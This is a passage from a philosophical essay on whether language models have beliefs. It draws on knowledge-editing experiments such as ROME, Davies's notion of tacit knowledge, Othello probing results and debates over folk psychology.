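Line 2 requires an edit to change everything that follows from a fact and nothing else. Any system that stores its knowledge as something like a map may be unable to meet this requirement. If someone moves a town on a map, its distances to all the other towns change automatically, so nobody can change just one of those distances.

Chalmers counts map-like representations as generalized propositional attitudes because they represent the world accurately or inaccurately, though they are not built like sentences. The transformer that Nishi and colleagues trained on three rings of entities may have stored its facts this way. It was good at inferring facts it had not been taught, but changing one fact could badly damage the others. Crowding probably explains the damage to unrelated rings, but this is still a clear case in which editing worked poorly even though the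 stored facts were not isolated.

Whether such a system has beliefs depends on how strictly we read line 1. A person who finds her way around a city with a mental map believes that the station is north of the river, and we would say so without checking whether she could lose that belief without losing others. If folk psychology requires beliefs to be separable in this way, it may be wrong about some human beliefs too.

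### Tacit knowledge

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) uses ROME to argue that some language models probably have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Budding does not argue that the models have beliefs.

Davies wanted a notion of tacit knowledge that falls between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it contains the rule in a form that someone can read off, as a database does. It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits it. Conformity is too weak to tell us how a system works. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and to the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. Tacit knowledge requires something inside the system that explains why its behaviour fits the rule.

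Budding explains Davies's three conditions with an imaginary network that reads prompts about landmarks and answers "Paris" or "Berlin":

- The inputs and outputs must represent something. The network meets this condition because its prompts are about landmarks and its answers are cities.
- Inputs that share a pattern must go through a shared mechanism, which Davies calls a "causal common factor". For example, one mechanism should handle all the prompts about where the Eiffel Tower is, however they are worded.
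- Those inputs must also share a property that makes the network process them with that mechanism.

A network that had memorized the answer to each prompt separately would behave the same way but would lack a causal common factor. An intervention can tell the two apart, because changing a common factor should change the answers to every prompt about the tower's location, while changing one memorized pair should change only one answer. This also addresses W. V. Quine's objection to the idea of tacit knowledge, that many different rules can fit the same behaviour and we can't tell which of them guides it.

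Davies thought that networks with distributed representations would fail the last condition. In such a network, the pattern for coffee differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single property that all inputs about coffee share. Budding proposes a weaker condition, which requires only that inputs with similar meanings have similar vectors. The ROME results are evidence for a common factor, because a single edit usually changed the answers to reworded prompts as well and mostly left answers about other subjects alone.

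Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits don't generalize, and others affect unrelated prompts, so the edits may have missed the common factor, or the factors may overlap. Edits also work about as well in places that causal tracing doesn't identify, which suggests that it may not reliably locate the common factors. These factors could also be spread over several layers. The experiments used early models. Some philosophers also doubt that tacit knowledge is knowledge, or that it involves belief, because people use beliefs in a much wider range of situations than tacit knowledge. Budding sets that debate aside.

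### Are paraphrases enough?

ROME provides better evidence of a common factor for the Eiffel Tower in general than for its location in particular. Prompts that begin with the tower's name all produce the same key, so they meet even Davies's original condition of a shared property. But prompts about the tower's height and designer also produce that key, so the mechanism that ROME changes is used for other facts about the tower too.

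An edit can also create a common factor where there was none. If all the prompts about the tower pass through the same point, a strong enough signal inserted there will change all the answers, even if the model stored the original fact somewhere else. Davies anticipated something like this in a 1991 paper that Egan discusses, where he required the shared mechanism to connect inputs to outputs, and not just to be a component "somewhere along the way". Removing a fact would be a better test than inserting one. If disabling a mechanism made the model unable to locate the tower, however the question was worded, but left its other knowledge intact, we would have good evidence that the original fact had a common factor. The closest result so far comes from disabling the neuron for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B, but that affected facts about Obama in general.

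Even if success on paraphrases showed that a model had tacit knowledge, it would not show that the model had a belief, because paraphrases only test whether the model recognizes the same question in different words. The result of Davies's test depends on which questions we group together. An edited model may have a common factor for all the prompts that ask for the tower's city, but none that also covers questions about its country or about which landmarks are in Rome. This is compatible with tacit knowledge, which may have only a narrow use. For example, a speaker can use a rule of grammar to form sentences without being able to state it or use it for anything else. But a person who believes that the tower is in Rome can use that belief to plan a holiday, win a bet or correct a guidebook.

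Davies did connect common mechanisms with inference in the 1991 paper. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can conclude that both are unmarried. Davies argued that both inferences come from a grasp of the same concept, so a single mechanism should produce both. He concluded that if human minds turned out to be distributed networks without such mechanisms, people would not have beliefs. Egan replies that ordinary people have no view about such mechanisms, and that Davies has added a theory of mental computation to folk psychology.

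Egan seems right about what ordinary people assume. A shared mechanism may not be part of what we mean by belief, but it can still make a practical difference. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues made the upper and lower layers of a small transformer share weights, the model became able to use isolated facts as the second step of an inference, which is closer to how a person uses beliefs.

### Edits to a model's current state

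Some edits to activations have the right consequences, so line 3 is false if it covers every kind of edit. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. They then changed the activations to represent a different piece on a square. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the rules for the altered board.

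This is close to what line 2 requires. The researchers changed one fact about the board, and the model's next moves changed accordingly. But Othello is a small domain with strict rules, and later work suggests that the model relies on many local rules that sometimes conflict. The board also changes with every move, so its current state can only be in the activations. The experiment therefore changed something like a current judgment, while ROME is meant to change a lasting belief.

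Goldstein and Levinstein cite the work of Meng and colleagues and the Othello experiment as evidence that a model's representations affect its output. They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs. Jerry Fodor, whose theory they discuss, required mental representations to affect behaviour and to do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Edited facts usually meet the first requirement, since they change the model's answers, but the model often fails to use them in reasoning.

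The distinction between lasting and current states also matters for the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a state is a belief only if its holder can change it in response to strong evidence. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the facts stored in them would fail this test. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model's activations do respond to evidence in the prompt. The model might therefore have current beliefs but no lasting ones, although its fixed representations could still guide inference. This would fit the finding that models often reason better with a fact in the prompt than with one edited into their weights. It would also mean that researchers who use knowledge editing to find beliefs have been looking in the wrong place. But such a model would be unlike a person, who at any moment is not thinking about most of what they believe.

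Goldstein and Levinstein think that the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs is instability, because small changes in a prompt can lead to very different behaviour. An edited model is unstable in this way if it places the tower in Rome when asked directly, but in France when asked which country it is in. They consider the response that each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs. That may help when a model plays chess in one conversation and writes poetry in another, but it helps less when the two answers about the tower come from the same conversation.

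### From missing states to missing beliefs

Even if lines 1 to 3 survived all these objections, and language models had no discrete states of the kind folk psychology describes, one could still resist line 5. Ramsey and colleagues point out that people can be badly wrong about something that exists. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus did not show that there were no planets. Chemists, however, concluded that phlogiston did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling these cases apart, and call it "a judgment call".

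The philosopher William Lycan expected the word "belief" to refer to some information-bearing state, even if that state had only a few of the properties common sense gives beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues object that, by the same reasoning, we could say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. For language models, the answer should depend on which properties are missing. If a model's stored facts guided its reasoning but no editing method could separate them cleanly, it would be natural to say that we had been wrong about how beliefs are stored. If the stored facts did nothing except complete familiar sentences, there would be much less reason to call them beliefs.

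Even a clean edit would not show that a model has beliefs. Anyone can change one entry in a dictionary without affecting the others, but as Hofweber and colleagues note, a dictionary carries information without knowing anything. Millière and Buckner describe a stricter standard, proposed by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, under which a belief-like state should track the truth, fit with the model's other states, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide the model's output. An edited fact can guide the answer to a direct question but still fit badly with the model's other states.

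Some philosophers think that having a belief is just having the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions, a view that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls narrow dispositionalism. On this view, how a fact is stored makes no difference to whether the model believes it. But a failure to draw conclusions from the fact still counts against belief, because drawing them is one of those dispositions.
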